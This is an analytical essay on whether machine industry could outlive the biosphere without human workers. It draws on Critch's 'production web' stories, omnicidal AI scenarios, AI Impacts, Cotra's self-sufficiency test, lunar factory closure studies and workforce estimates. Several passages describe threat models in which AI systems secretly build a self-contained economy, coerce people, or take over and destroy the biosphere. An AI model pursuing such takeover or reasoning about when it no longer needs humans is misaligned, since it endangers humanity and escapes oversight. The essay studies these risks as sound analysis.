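# Human labor as the hidden biosphere dependency of machine industry

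## Why machines seem able to outlive the biosphere, and where people come in

Machine industry is the network of mines, refineries, factories, chip plants, power systems and transport that makes, powers and repairs computers and robots. It depends on human labor, and its workers need the biosphere to live, meaning all living things and the systems they maintain, including soils, fisheries, fresh water and breathable air. This indirect dependence matters in debates about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers expect machines to survive environmental damage that would kill humanity.

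The asymmetry claim is that machines and their industry could continue after environmental damage that would kill humans. It seems plausible because computers do not eat or breathe, and a solar panel generates as much power on a dead wheat field as on bare rock. On this view, if people and machines ever competed for the same land and water, only people would have the weakness of depending on the biosphere. The counterargument is that machines also depend on it for as long as they need people to dig the ore, run the chip plants and mend the power lines.

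### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a strong version of this claim in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a set of stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or AI system causing it.

The main story starts with technology companies selling "management assistants", software that analyzes a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff, and firms that don't adopt it fall behind. The more automated firms deal faster with one another, so a small economy forms among them. It includes companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Critch calls this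 group a production web and stipulates that it can run "with no input from companies outside the web". Within a few years software and robots replace the human workers at most of its firms. Goods become very cheap and regulators lose track of the transactions. By the time people agree that the web endangers their survival, they rely on it too heavily to shut it down. The web then gradually depletes or destroys resources that Critch describes as "critical to human survival but non-critical to machines", such as arable land, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

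The claim depends on the web already supplying itself by the time the farmland goes. But a web that needs no outside companies may still need people. If its power plants still employed a few thousand electricians, it would need farms to feed them, and farming is not among the sectors Critch names. The story's ending therefore requires every worker to be replaced, and in the 2021 version full replacement happens only at "most" of the companies.

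In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) added freight and logistics to the web of companies, which they described as "operating with no human involvement". They also compared the AI industry to a colony that at first depends on its home country and revolts once it can manage alone. In their step-by-step analysis, the companies lose their commercial reasons to protect human well-being only after the loop of production closes.

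Later versions keep that sequence. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), robots first overtake humans in almost all paid work. Solar panels then displace crops, and pollution builds up that is toxic to people but "of no consequence to machines". In another, ruling AI systems privately build a "self-contained economy" of robots, and only then harvest the biosphere for materials and fuel. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an overview of the theory of the same name, forecasts that artificial general intelligence will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for all biological life. But the theory covers only AI systems comprehensive enough to form "fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems".

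Critch means this as a forecast as well as a story. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gave about a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI and die out through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. He expected that enough industries to sustain a non-human economy would be automated first.

These papers claim that machines would survive a dead biosphere, but only in a future industry that already runs without human workers. Applying that conclusion to today's machines is a mistake, because industry still depends on human workers.

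### The counterargument

Without that condition, the asymmetry claim runs into a short argument:

1. Machines wear out, and they stop when their power does.
2. Replacing and powering them takes mines, factories, chip plants and electricity grids.
3. Those facilities need human workers.
4. Workers, and the people who supply them, need food, water and breathable air, which the biosphere provides.
5. So damage to the biosphere that kills the workers eventually stops the machines.

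AI Impacts, a research group, makes much the same argument against the idea of an AI that kills everyone at once. People run the power plants, parts break, and GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation) last about five to seven years, so an AI that killed all humans today would probably doom itself.

All four premises are empirical, but some are much more certain than others. The claim that machines wear out is about as certain as an empirical claim can be. Even if GPUs last much longer than the figure given, the argument still holds, but over a longer period. The need for mines and chip plants is less certain because it depends on hardware being like today's. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, imagines AI that eventually runs in microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, which copy themselves within hours from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen.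 An industry built that way would not need quartz mines or people to work in them.

The premise that industry needs human workers is true today, but each job a machine takes over makes it a little less true, and full automation would make it false. People would still need food, but machines would no longer need people, so the conclusion that machine industry depends on the biosphere through its workers would no longer hold.

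Short of that point, automation weakens the argument only in part. If a chip plant needed ten people instead of thousands, those ten would be just as indispensable, and they would still need food and air. But it might be possible to keep ten people alive on stored food in a sealed building, which would be far harder to do for a whole workforce and everyone who supplies it.

The argument also doesn't specify how long "eventually" is. Equipment keeps running for a while on stored fuel and spare parts, and if it runs long enough, the surviving machines might learn to do the work people did. AI Impacts concedes that an AI could perhaps work out the whole supply chain on its own, but answers that it would be gambling its future on skills it had never tested. A commenter on the post agreed that an AI would need humans for more than zero days, but thought the interesting question was how many more,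 and complained that the post ignored obvious partial fixes. The complaint is fair, since the five steps establish that there is a limit but not how long it is.

They also don't establish that any humans survive. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differing opinions about AI risk, records only one speaker who argues that some would. This speaker reasons that if civilization collapsed, AI that could not sustain itself without human infrastructure would die out while some humans lived on, so such AI cannot end the species. This may be right, but people depend on machines too. *Delineating the technosphere* (Galbraith et al., 2025) estimates that without the technosphere, meaning everything humans have built, from roads to computers, no more than a few million people could have food, drinking water or shelter. More than 8 billion are alive now. The number who could survive would presumably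 be lower still if the soil and rivers were also ruined.

Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat humans kindly because their existence depended on ours. Lo and Zhao (2026) build a mathematical model from this remark in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In the model, AI systems that share the same technology sometimes fail together, and humans restore them. AI activity that serves only its own growth harms humans, and the harm rises with the amount of AI per person. When the human population falls, people restore less AI, so the next shared failure shrinks the AI population further, which reduces the harm. This feedback keeps the human population from reaching zero as long as AI cannot restore itself. The protection can disappear once AI recovers from failures without human help.

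That result depends on harm shrinking when the machines do, but environmental damage often outlasts its source. Groundwater can stay poisoned long after the factory that poisoned it has closed. The kind of brake Lo and Zhao describe could therefore restrain the machines too late to protect people.

It also matters whether anyone can foresee the limit. AI Impacts considers an AI with long-term goals, which would hold off killing its own suppliers if it understood that it depended on them. The firms in Critch's production web have no planner above them. If they still needed workers, each might keep draining its aquifer until its own repair crews ran short of water. The firms' dependence on workers would then stop them, but it would not have deterred them from draining the aquifers.

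### The technician's breakfast

Some of industry's reliance on nature is obvious. *The Symbiotic Technobiosphere*, an essay on an Oregon State University blog, points out that burning fossil fuel uses oxygen, which photosynthesis supplies. This is direct dependence, meaning an industry's own use of something from nature. Critch lists oxygen as "non-critical" to machines, but it is critical to a data center powered by a gas-fired power station. Engineering can often remove direct dependence, though. Solar panels and nuclear reactors generate electricity without burning anything, and a grid could switch to them without automating any jobs.

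Dependence through labor is an industry's need for the food, water and air that keep alive its workers and the people who supply them. A server needs no food, but it needs a technician to replace its failed power supply, and the technician has to eat. Supplying that food takes farms, mills, trucking and waterworks, whose workers also need food. Powering the server with solar panels instead of a gas turbine does not remove this dependence.

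This kind of dependence is easy to overlook because no machine consumes the food and no machine company buys it. A data center's accounts show electricity, chips, cooling and wages. The food appears only in the workers' household spending, so a map of trade between firms tends to leave it out. Critch, in the 2024 essay, lists agriculture with healthcare, education and entertainment among the industries that serve humans and not machines. That classification is correct for an economy without workers, but in an economy with workers, a wheat farm serves the machines indirectly by feeding the people who work on them.

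The Earth scientist Peter Haff described the same arrangement in general terms, without mentioning AI. *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (2014) gives six rules for how large-scale technology works. Under the "rule of performance", most humans must do at least some tasks that keep the technosphere going. Under the "rule of provision", a system must give its parts an environment in which they can do their work. *The Rule of Provision* (Haff, 2018) illustrates this with a shirt, which provides a buttonhole of the right size and thread strong enough to hold the button. In return, the button holds the shirt closed. If the button cracks and can no longer do that, it ends up in the trash.

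Haff's example both weakens and supports the asymmetry claim. An industry that depends on human labor fails unless it keeps people in working condition. Once people stop doing its work, the rule of provision no longer requires it to keep them at all, and Critch's story begins at that point.

### From ore to electricity

How much human labor is involved depends on how far machine industry extends beyond the data center. In Cotra's sketch of the main supply chain, specialized mines dig high-purity quartz, which manufacturers turn into thin silicon discs called wafers. Chip plants, or fabs, use lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto the wafers with light, and etch the patterns into working chips. Builders put up large halls to hold the chips, and power stations supply the halls with electricity through the grid. Every part of this chain needs upkeep, which Cotra likens to a living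 body's constant battle against entropy.

The industries that sustain machines also depend on one another. Mines need electricity and trucks, the trucks contain chips, and the grid's cables and transformers need copper from other mines. AI Impacts notes that each step in making advanced GPUs has only a few key suppliers, in different parts of the world. Some of the work doesn't look like high technology. In Cotra and Lee's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee mentions the people who climb telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect it. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. If Collier is right, the machines depend on many workers whose jobs have no direct connection to AI.

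Whether machines could outlive the biosphere therefore depends on what should count as independence from human labor, and on how close the mines, chip plants, power systems and robots of late 2026 have come to it. Cotra proposes a demanding standard, an AI population that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. A less demanding standard would give an earlier date.

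## How to test whether machine industry can run without people

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) sets the standard of an AI population that could keep copying itself if every human died. This is a good place to start because it removes every human worker. The standard covers the AI systems together with whatever chips, robots, factories and power plants exist at that time.

The test removes everybody, truck drivers and plumbers as well as chip engineers, so there is no need to decide which jobs belong to the AI industry. It also rules out forced labor. Cotra writes in *Planned Obsolescence* that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while relying on people for key physical tasks. Such systems would fail the test because they would still depend on human workers, who need food.

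To pass, an AI must also have robots already doing the work. It might be capable of running power plants through robots while the plants still employed people. If those people died, it would have to build and deploy the robots before the grid failed. Cotra allows that it might succeed, but she wants the test to depend on deployment, partly because she expects firms to automate quickly once they can. This is clearly the right choice for the asymmetry claim, because if harvests fail in a particular year, industry has to run with the robots that exist that year.

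Cotra notes that an AI population could grow at first by compressing its models so that more copies fit on the same hardware. The number of copies could therefore rise for a while even as the chips wore out, so a useful test has to track the hardware.

### Running, replacing and growing

Machines could continue without people in three senses, each harder than the last. The easiest is keeping existing machines running, which means operating the power plant, clearing the filters and swapping failed pumps for spares. The second is replacement, which is much harder because once the spares run out, machines have to cast new pumps and eventually rebuild the foundry. The third is growth, which means making more machines than wear out.

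Freitas and Zachary (1981) drew similar distinctions between repair, replication and growth when they described a robot factory for the Moon. Their definition of repair includes replacing a worn component, wherever the new one comes from. The source matters a great deal here, because an industry that depends on stored spares can run only until they run out.

The asymmetry claim requires that machine industry can replace its machines without people. An industry that only keeps its existing machines running will eventually stop. The claim does not require growth on the scale Cotra has in mind, over many orders of magnitude and with new science along the way. A machine industry that stayed the same size for a thousand years after the last human died would still have outlived the biosphere.

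Even an industry that stayed the same size would have to extend itself a little, because mines run out. So a machine industry counts as self-sufficient here if it could maintain, replace and extend itself indefinitely after every human died. This test is slightly easier to pass than Cotra's, but far harder than just keeping the power on.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra added a way to measure progress towards this point: the share of output that a sector would lose if people stopped working in it. She writes that this loss is, and always has been, 100% in every major sector. Combine harvesters, for example, would sit idle if nobody did any farm work. She also warns that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple their median forecast.

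A sector first reaches adequacy when removing all the people would cut its output by less than 100%, so that machines alone can produce something, however little. At parity, removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing all the people would. At supremacy, removing the people would raise output. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human who joins a strong chess program can only weaken its play.

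A sector that has reached parity has also reached adequacy. No sector can lose more than 100% of its output, so removing the AI systems can reduce output more than removing the people only if removing the people reduces it by less than 100%. The two losses needn't add up to 100%, because people and machines work together. Machines can account for nearly all of a sector's productivity and still produce nothing without people. Cotra guesses that removing modern machinery from farming would cut yields by well over 90%, but removing people would still cut them by 100%.

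Adequacy is a weaker condition than self-sufficiency in two ways. First, it applies to one sector at a time, so a chip plant could reach it while buying its gases from a supplier that employed people. Cotra deals with this by applying the scale to "AI production" as a whole, meaning all the chip plants, equipment makers, power stations and everything else that goes into making and running AI. Second, adequacy doesn't require production to keep up with wear. If the whole chain ran unattended but made only ten new pumps for every twelve that broke, it would have reached adequacy but would eventually run out of working pumps. Machines become self-sufficient only when they can replace equipment at least as fast as it wears out.

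Cotra points out that nobody is likely to notice the exact moment of adequacy, because no company would hand over its work when machines could only just manage it. Nobody can run the dead-humans test either. The alternative is to work out from an industry's structure whether it could supply itself, as engineers have done for imaginary factories since the mid-twentieth century.

### Von Neumann's sea of parts

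In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to study whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university notes, explains that factories are more complicated than the things they make, so complexity seems to decrease from maker to product. Von Neumann was looking for a threshold of complexity above which machines could build others as complicated as themselves.

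Von Neumann's "kinematic" machine floats among spare parts and carries a memory tape of instructions. It picks up parts, throws back the wrong ones, and continues until it has assembled a duplicate. Then it copies its tape into the duplicate and switches it on. Because the machine copies the tape separately, the tape never has to contain a description of itself. This answers the old objection that self-reproduction leads to an infinite regress. Von Neumann later proved the point rigorously for patterns on an endless checkerboard.

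This showed that self-reproduction involves no logical contradiction, but it showed little about factories, because the sea supplies finished parts. Von Neumann also put off the question of fuel and, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, never produced a full design. He knew that the problem becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. A later NASA team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete.

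### The lunar factory

That team met at Santa Clara University in the summer of 1980 to design a factory that could build copies of itself on the Moon. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the results in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. A 100-ton "seed" of robots and equipment would land, spend a year setting itself up as a disk-shaped factory 120 meters across, and then turn lunar soil into 100 tons of new machinery a year. Solar cells on a canopy would power it.

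The team's central concept was closure, the share of its needs for parts, materials, energy and information that a production system can meet by itself. They divided it into three kinds. Matter closure means the system can obtain and shape all the materials and parts it is built from. Energy closure means it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do so. Information closure means it can direct the whole process. The system must also make enough of each item fast enough, since a factory that can make every type of bearing may still make too few or make them too slowly.

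Designing for full closure is tedious. The engineer lists every component, finds the ones the factory can't make, and adds machines to make them. Those machines have their own components, some of which the factory may not be able to make either. The list converges on a finite set of machines if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind of part to produce it; otherwise it never ends. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later engineering study, states the same requirement that the factory make all of its components and all the tools that make them.

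Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90 to 96% closure was possible for some products. The remaining 4 to 10% would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The team measured this dependence with the "Tukey Ratio", which is the mass of outside supplies divided by the mass of everything the system needs, and is zero for a fully closed system.

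The team calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to obtain the chemical elements in each kilogram of its own machinery. Between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90% of what it needed. But supplying all of it would take 45 kilograms for a design restricted to 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a mixture of 84 elements based on what American industry consumed in the 1970s. The team concluded that it might well be cheaper to stop at 90 or 95% and import the rest.

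There is a further reason to import electronics. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes an observation that making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment, which makes chips the leading candidate for "vitamins", the parts a factory imports instead of making. Importing them hardly affects the Tukey Ratio, which is based on mass. But without chips, a lunar factory's robots would have no controllers, and the factory would stop as surely as if it had run out of steel.

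All these figures cover parts and materials. Human work appears in the scheme only under information closure, as supervision from Earth. The engineers gave it little attention because they wanted to know whether a set of machines can make all of its own components. Freitas and Gilbreath cite the industrial economy on Earth, "manned by humans", as proof that one can. Freitas and Merkle add Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit. With tens of thousands of workers, it achieved nearly complete parts closure, taking in iron ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and making almost every part of a car.

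Freitas and Merkle consider the objection that an economy run by people proves little, because it would soon end if people stopped having children. They reply that medicine might one day abolish aging, and that an economy that makes all its own equipment deserves to be called self-replicating no matter who controls it. The second reply is reasonable as a choice of definition, but neither supports the asymmetry claim, since people who never aged would still need food. Their evidence for information closure has a similar weakness, because the computer viruses they cite copy themselves without help but run on computers that people power and repair.

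So closure is the right test, but its list of inputs is too short. The list must also include labor and the inputs that labor itself requires.

### Labor as a product made from food

Economists can test whether machine industry can run without people by using an input-output table, a method Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The table records what each industry uses up to make one unit of its product. Most such tables list household consumption separately from the industries, as the purpose of production. To trace how industry depends on the biosphere through labor, economists treat households as another industry, which uses food and produces labor.

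A small invented economy is enough to show what changes. It has three products, and labor needs only food:

| To make one unit of | Machines used up | Food used up | Labor used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Food | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Labor | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The top row shows no food because machine makers buy none, but making a machine still requires food indirectly. One machine takes 0.1 units of labor, and those workers eat 0.05 units of food. Growing that food wears out 0.01 units of machines and takes another 0.005 units of labor, and those farm workers eat too. The factory also wears out 0.4 machines, and replacing them takes more labor and food. Each round of requirements is smaller than the one before, so the total is finite.

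Three equations add up all the rounds at once. Let M, F and L be the total amounts of machines, food and labor that the economy must produce in order to deliver one machine to the customer, after covering everything used up on the way:

- M = 1 + 0.4M + 0.2F
- F = 0.5L
- L = 0.1M + 0.1F

Substituting the third equation into the second gives F = 0.05M + 0.05F, so F is about 0.0526M. Substituting that into the first gives M ≈ 1.696, so F ≈ 0.089. Each machine delivered therefore requires about 0.089 units of food.

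If the table leaves out households, it lists no inputs for producing labor. The equations then give M ≈ 1.667 and F = 0, even though the workers eat as much as before.

Suppose automation cuts the labor needed per machine by 95%, from 0.1 units to 0.005. The food needed per machine also falls by about 95%, to about 0.0044, so by this measure the sector depends far less on farms. But if the food supply falls to zero, so does labor, and machine production stops completely, as it would have before automation.

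The result changes only when the labor requirement reaches zero. The machine sector's equation is then M = 1 + 0.4M, which has no term for food or labor, and the sector can continue alone because 0.4 is less than 1. If making a machine wore out 1.2 machines, the sector would run down even without needing workers. The same point about speed separates adequacy from self-sufficiency, and it resembles the lunar team's condition that each part should need fewer than one new part.

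### Basic goods and the growth rate

In *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* (1960), the economist Piero Sraffa called a product "basic" if it enters, directly or indirectly, into the production of every product. In this example, machines, food and labor are all basic as long as the machine sector uses any labor. If that labor falls to zero, food and labor stop being basic because making machines no longer requires them, but machines stay basic because farms still use them. People would then depend on machines without machines depending on people, which is the one-way relationship the asymmetry claim describes.

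Whether food counts as basic also depends on the accounting. Sraffa at first treated wages as the workers' subsistence, on the same footing as fuel for engines. He then treated them as a share of the surplus, and acknowledged the drawback that this removes the necessities of life from the basic group. An input-output table without households has the same drawback.

Von Neumann avoided it in his other contribution to this subject, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (reprinted 1971). The paper describes an economy in which goods are made mostly from each other, often in circles, and finds the fastest rate at which the whole economy can grow. The model does not distinguish between producers and consumers, as Peskin explains in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* (2019). What workers eat counts as an input to whatever they are making. The machine process in the invented economy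 would therefore have 0.05 for food, where the first table has zero.

Suppose each process takes one period and the economy puts everything it makes back into production. Its fastest steady growth can then be compared with the other results:

| Labor per machine | Food behind each machine delivered | Fastest growth per period | Machine output without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.089 | 134% | None |
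| 0.005 (95% less) | 0.0044 | 149% | None |
| 0 | 0 | 150% | Continues |

Going from 95% automation to full automation raises the growth rate by about one percentage point. An owner of machine factories would barely notice the difference in a good year, so they would have little commercial reason to pay for it. The commercial reward may be larger in reality, for instance if skilled workers are scarce, but it won't necessarily match the last step's importance for survival.

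Von Neumann's model assumes that every process uses or produces at least a little of every good, because otherwise the economy might break up into disconnected parts. This assumption holds at 95% automation but fails at 100%, because a self-sufficient machine industry would be one of those disconnected parts. Michio Morishima's 1960 version, which HET Website's *Von Neumann System* sets out, lists labor separately and makes it a necessary input to every process. That was uncontroversial in 1960, but Cotra's forecast that AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient by 2036 implies that it will probably soon be false across the whole chain of machine production.

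### Where the method goes wrong

An input-output table assumes fixed proportions between inputs and output. If a machine takes 0.1 units of labor to make, half the labor makes half the machines. A real plant that is short of technicians can postpone inspections, run its equipment harder, put managers on the night shift or accept more defects. The table also leaves out stored goods, so machine output stops in the same period as the food supply. Real workers could live on stored grain for some time, and real machines would keep running after the workers had gone. The method therefore overstates how abruptly output would fail. It can identify which inputs an industry eventually can't do without, but not when losing them would stop production.

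The example also can't prove that labor is essential, because it assumes this by putting a number above zero in the labor column. If a factory without workers would still produce 2% of its usual output, it has reached adequacy, and the table's answer of "none" is wrong. Evidence for the assumption has to come from actual mines, chip plants and power systems.

The table understates how critical labor is in one respect. In it, every hour of work is interchangeable, so losing 1% of the workforce reduces output by 1%. If that 1% includes the only people who can recalibrate a particular lithography machine, output could fall by far more.

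### What "95% automated" leaves open

In the 1970s, Japan's trade ministry sponsored a study called "Methodology for Unmanned Manufacturing". According to Freitas and Zachary, the factory it envisaged would have a crew of ten and replace a conventional factory that employed about 750. For most business purposes, a cut of nearly 99% makes "unmanned" a fair description. But the ten were presumably needed, and whether the factory could run without people depends on what they were needed for.

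Timothy B. Lee expects automation to keep producing this kind of factory. In his debate with Cotra, he argues that the cheapest arrangement is usually a specialized robot that does most of a job, plus a person who brings it parts or repairs it. On this view, firms will automate 95 to 99% of the work, hire people for the rest, and expand the whole system. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remainder. If Lee is right, machine industry could become enormous and almost fully automated but still be no more able to run without people than it is now.

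A percentage also doesn't show how the remaining human work is arranged. Suppose that 95 of a country's 100 copper mines run without human labor, on site or elsewhere, and the other five need crews. If everyone died, the country would lose about 5% of its copper production. Now suppose that making a chip takes 100 steps, 95 of which run without people. If everyone died, chip production would stop, even though both industries are 95% automated. One copper mine can replace another, but an etching machine can't replace a missing supplier of the gas it uses. Supply chains for machines include both kinds of dependency, so an average over the whole chain shows little about whether it could run without people.

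Some planners see partial dependence as a stage on the way to independence. In *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2017) propose landing as little as 12 metric tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People would operate it remotely at first, and it would progress to full closure in steps. In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) describes a similar path for an AI-run industry in space and argues that dependence on Earth is "neither binary nor permanent". He is right that imports can shrink steadily, but at each stage the industry either would or would not eventually fail if they stopped. That dependence can last until the industry makes the last vital part locally.

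The amount of labor still matters, since a small crew is easier to feed from stores than a large one. In the invented economy, a store of food that kept the original machine sector going for one year would last the 95% automated one about twenty years. Cotra similarly argues that AI systems would need something like a functioning society if they depended on a million workers, but that a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough if they needed only a few hundred.

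She also expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs throughout the chain, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. Finding out would require knowing how many workers remain, what each does, and what would stop if they didn't turn up.

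## How many people the machines depend on

In their debate, Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed without offering a calculation. Cotra said she was craving a detailed map of the supply chain that would list what humans and robots do at each stage, so that somebody could track the number of people needed as it shrinks.

The closest thing to that map appears to be Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026), an interactive atlas that follows AI's supply chain from quartz mines to chatbots. It covers 109 stages and 394 sites in 15 countries. It gives each stage a location, description, sources and confidence rating, but no worker count, so a headcount for late 2026 still has to come from sector totals and assumptions.

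### Where to stop counting

The narrowest count includes only the people who handle the product or the power: miners, chip plant staff, power workers and data center technicians. It leaves out everyone whose absence would stop those people from working a week or a year later.

A wider count adds suppliers, transport, construction and repair. For construction, *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that each megawatt of new data center capacity takes about 5 person-years of skilled work, and each megawatt of new generation about 6. It projects that generative AI in the United States will need about 50 gigawatts by 2030. Building that much data center capacity, with generation to match, would take 550,000 person-years, or 110,000 workers for five years. An industry that only maintained its size would need a much smaller construction workforce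 than today's. If the buildings and power stations last 20 years, replacing them as they wear out would take about 27,500 builders at any one time.

The widest count adds the people who feed, house, train and treat all these workers. Training alone adds many people. The science fiction writer Charles Stross pointed out in 2010 that a niche with 500 specialists has to train about 20 new ones a year, plus future trainers and extra people to allow for dropouts. Apprenticeships in the building trades take four to five years, according to CSIS. If Stross's specialists trained for that long, the niche would have 80 to 100 trainees to support at any time.

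Real supply chains cross these layers. Globaia traces Brazilian sugarcane into an insulating film inside Nvidia's GPUs, so some cane workers help supply chips as well as food. Ukrainian steel mills have supplied neon for the lasers in chip-printing machines, but it is unclear how many of their steelworkers to count. Neon is a tiny part of what a steel mill sells, so an accountant would assign almost none of them to chips, even though no one can collect the neon unless the mill runs.

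### What the official totals cover

The best official figures are for energy. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 76 million energy jobs worldwide in 2024. That total is too broad for this purpose because it includes people who build cars and insulate houses. Those two groups made up more than a third of energy jobs in 2019, according to an earlier IEA breakdown.

The electricity workforce is a better starting point. It reached 22.6 million in 2024, counting generation, transmission, distribution and storage, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast*. Even this figure is uncertain, because the same report puts growth over the previous five years at 3.9 million, which implies 18.7 million workers in 2019, while the IEA's earlier breakdown gives 19.8 million for that year.

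The IEA's numbers cover only part of the mining industry. Coal supply employed 6.3 million people in 2019, and by 2024 that had risen 8%, to about 6.8 million. The IEA's *World Energy Employment 2023* was the first edition to count jobs extracting copper, cobalt, nickel and lithium. These energy statistics do not include chip plants.

Adding sector totals together counts some people twice. A coal miner, for example, is counted in both mining and energy. The IEA notes that construction and manufacturing also include energy jobs, so a solar installer could be counted under both energy and construction. Double counting increases as the boundary widens to include the people who serve these workers, because the power workers who supply a miner's house are already in the electricity total.

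An input-output table avoids the problem by assigning each unit of output to a single use. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies the method to 398 sectors of the US economy to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. It tracks dollars instead of people, but including the number of workers per dollar in each sector could give something close to the count Cotra wants.

### A rough count

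Without that table, this section has to use a cruder calculation. Only the electricity total below is an official figure. The workforce figures for mining and chips, and all the shares, are round-number assumptions.

| Sector | Workforce | Share serving computing | Workers serving computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 22.6 million | 2–5% | 0.45–1.13 million |
| Mining | 20 million (assumed) | 1–5% | 0.20–1.00 million |
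| Chips | 2 million (assumed) | 30–100% | 0.60–2.00 million |
| Total | 44.6 million | | 1.25–4.13 million |

The shares for electricity and mining are low because most power and ore go to homes, vehicles, buildings and other industries. The range for chips is wide because many chips end up in phones, cars and washing machines, but the plants that make those chips and the plants that make AI chips buy from the same toolmakers, which might not survive on AI orders alone.

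The workers in the table also depend on suppliers, hauliers, builders and repairers. If each worker needs between one and three of these people, the total rises to between 2.5 and 16.5 million.

These workers' households also need people to support them. Suppose it takes 0.6 of a worker to supply what one worker's household consumes today. The supporting workers have households too, so the requirement repeats in rounds, as in the invented economy. Counting the original worker, the rounds add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5 workers for each one at the start. That gives a total of about 6 to 41 million workers, and Cotra's "tens of millions" fits the upper part of this range.

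Counting children, retired people and others without jobs, 6 to 41 million workers implies a population of roughly 13 to 90 million. This estimate uses the worldwide ratio of workers to people. The IEA estimates that energy employs about 2% of the world's workforce, which implies some 3.8 billion workers among more than 8 billion people. The machines depend only on the workers over a few years, but over a few decades they also depend on the children who will replace those workers.

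These estimates assume that an industry can shrink to the part that serves computing. Some can, such as coal mining, where a country could close 95% of its mines and run the rest with 5% of the miners. But a company that makes lithography machines needs nearly all its specialists whether it sells ten machines a year or a hundred, and a port or a railway needs much of its staff even when traffic is light. If the three sectors had to keep running at full size, the same multipliers would give 220 to 450 million workers. That range is somewhat too high because it counts some power workers and miners twice, once in the table and again as suppliers.

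The actual number lies between these extremes, probably nearer the smaller one. Mining and electricity employ most of the people, but both consist largely of many similar sites working in parallel, so they could shrink. The parts that can't shrink, such as the toolmakers, employ far fewer people.

### How small could a technological civilization be?

Other writers have instead asked how many people an entire technological society needs. Stross estimated between 100 million and 1 billion in a 2010 post quoted at length in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010). He based the upper figure on the rough combined population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. He based the lower one on the number of specialties involved, and guessed that civil aviation alone might need half a million people. According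 to *Charles Stross*, a set of notes from a separate interview, he said that industrial civilization probably needs at least a billion.

The economist John Quiggin reaches similar numbers from history. In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* (2025), he argues that in the second half of the twentieth century the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy required, and that their combined population stayed below a billion until 1980. He also makes an estimate from the United States, whose population he generously puts at 400 million. He adds 100 million people abroad who make its imports and another 100 million who supply those workers, for a total of 600 million.

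This is better evidence than Stross's because a society of about that size did exist. It shows that a billion people are enough, but it doesn't rule out a smaller number. It also leaves out the OECD's purchases of raw materials from poorer countries, on the grounds that they took relatively little labor. That is a serious omission for machine industry, because a chip plant needs its minerals however few people mine them. Tyler Cowen, replying to Stross on *Marginal Revolution*, had similarly pointed out that even very poor countries often supply valuable commodities. He guessed that if the world had only one billion people, mostly from wealthier countries, they would be about 15% poorer.

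A small, isolated population may also gradually lose complex skills, because learners copy their teachers imperfectly and there are fewer experts to copy. The political scientist Farrell (2010) took this idea from the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in *The Tasmania Effect*, a reply to Stross. Farrell disclaimed any expertise and noted that the argument seemed to rest more on modeling than on evidence. AI would presumably weaken the effect by permanently preserving whatever people had written down or filmed, though it could not preserve know-how nobody had recorded.

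All these figures describe societies that also run restaurants, airlines and universities for their own sake, which is much more than machines need. At the other extreme, one commenter on Quiggin's post bet that 500,000 to a million people could sustain an advanced civilization with the right automation, but gave no calculation.

### Cutting the number down

The minimum workforce would be smaller than today's if people stopped producing luxuries. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that construction, machinery, metals, vehicles and electronics make up about 10% of current US output, but would make up about 62% in an economy arranged to reproduce its own equipment as fast as possible, with services and consumer goods shrinking to make room. That economy has no human workers, though. One that still relied on people would also need farms, clinics and schools to support them.

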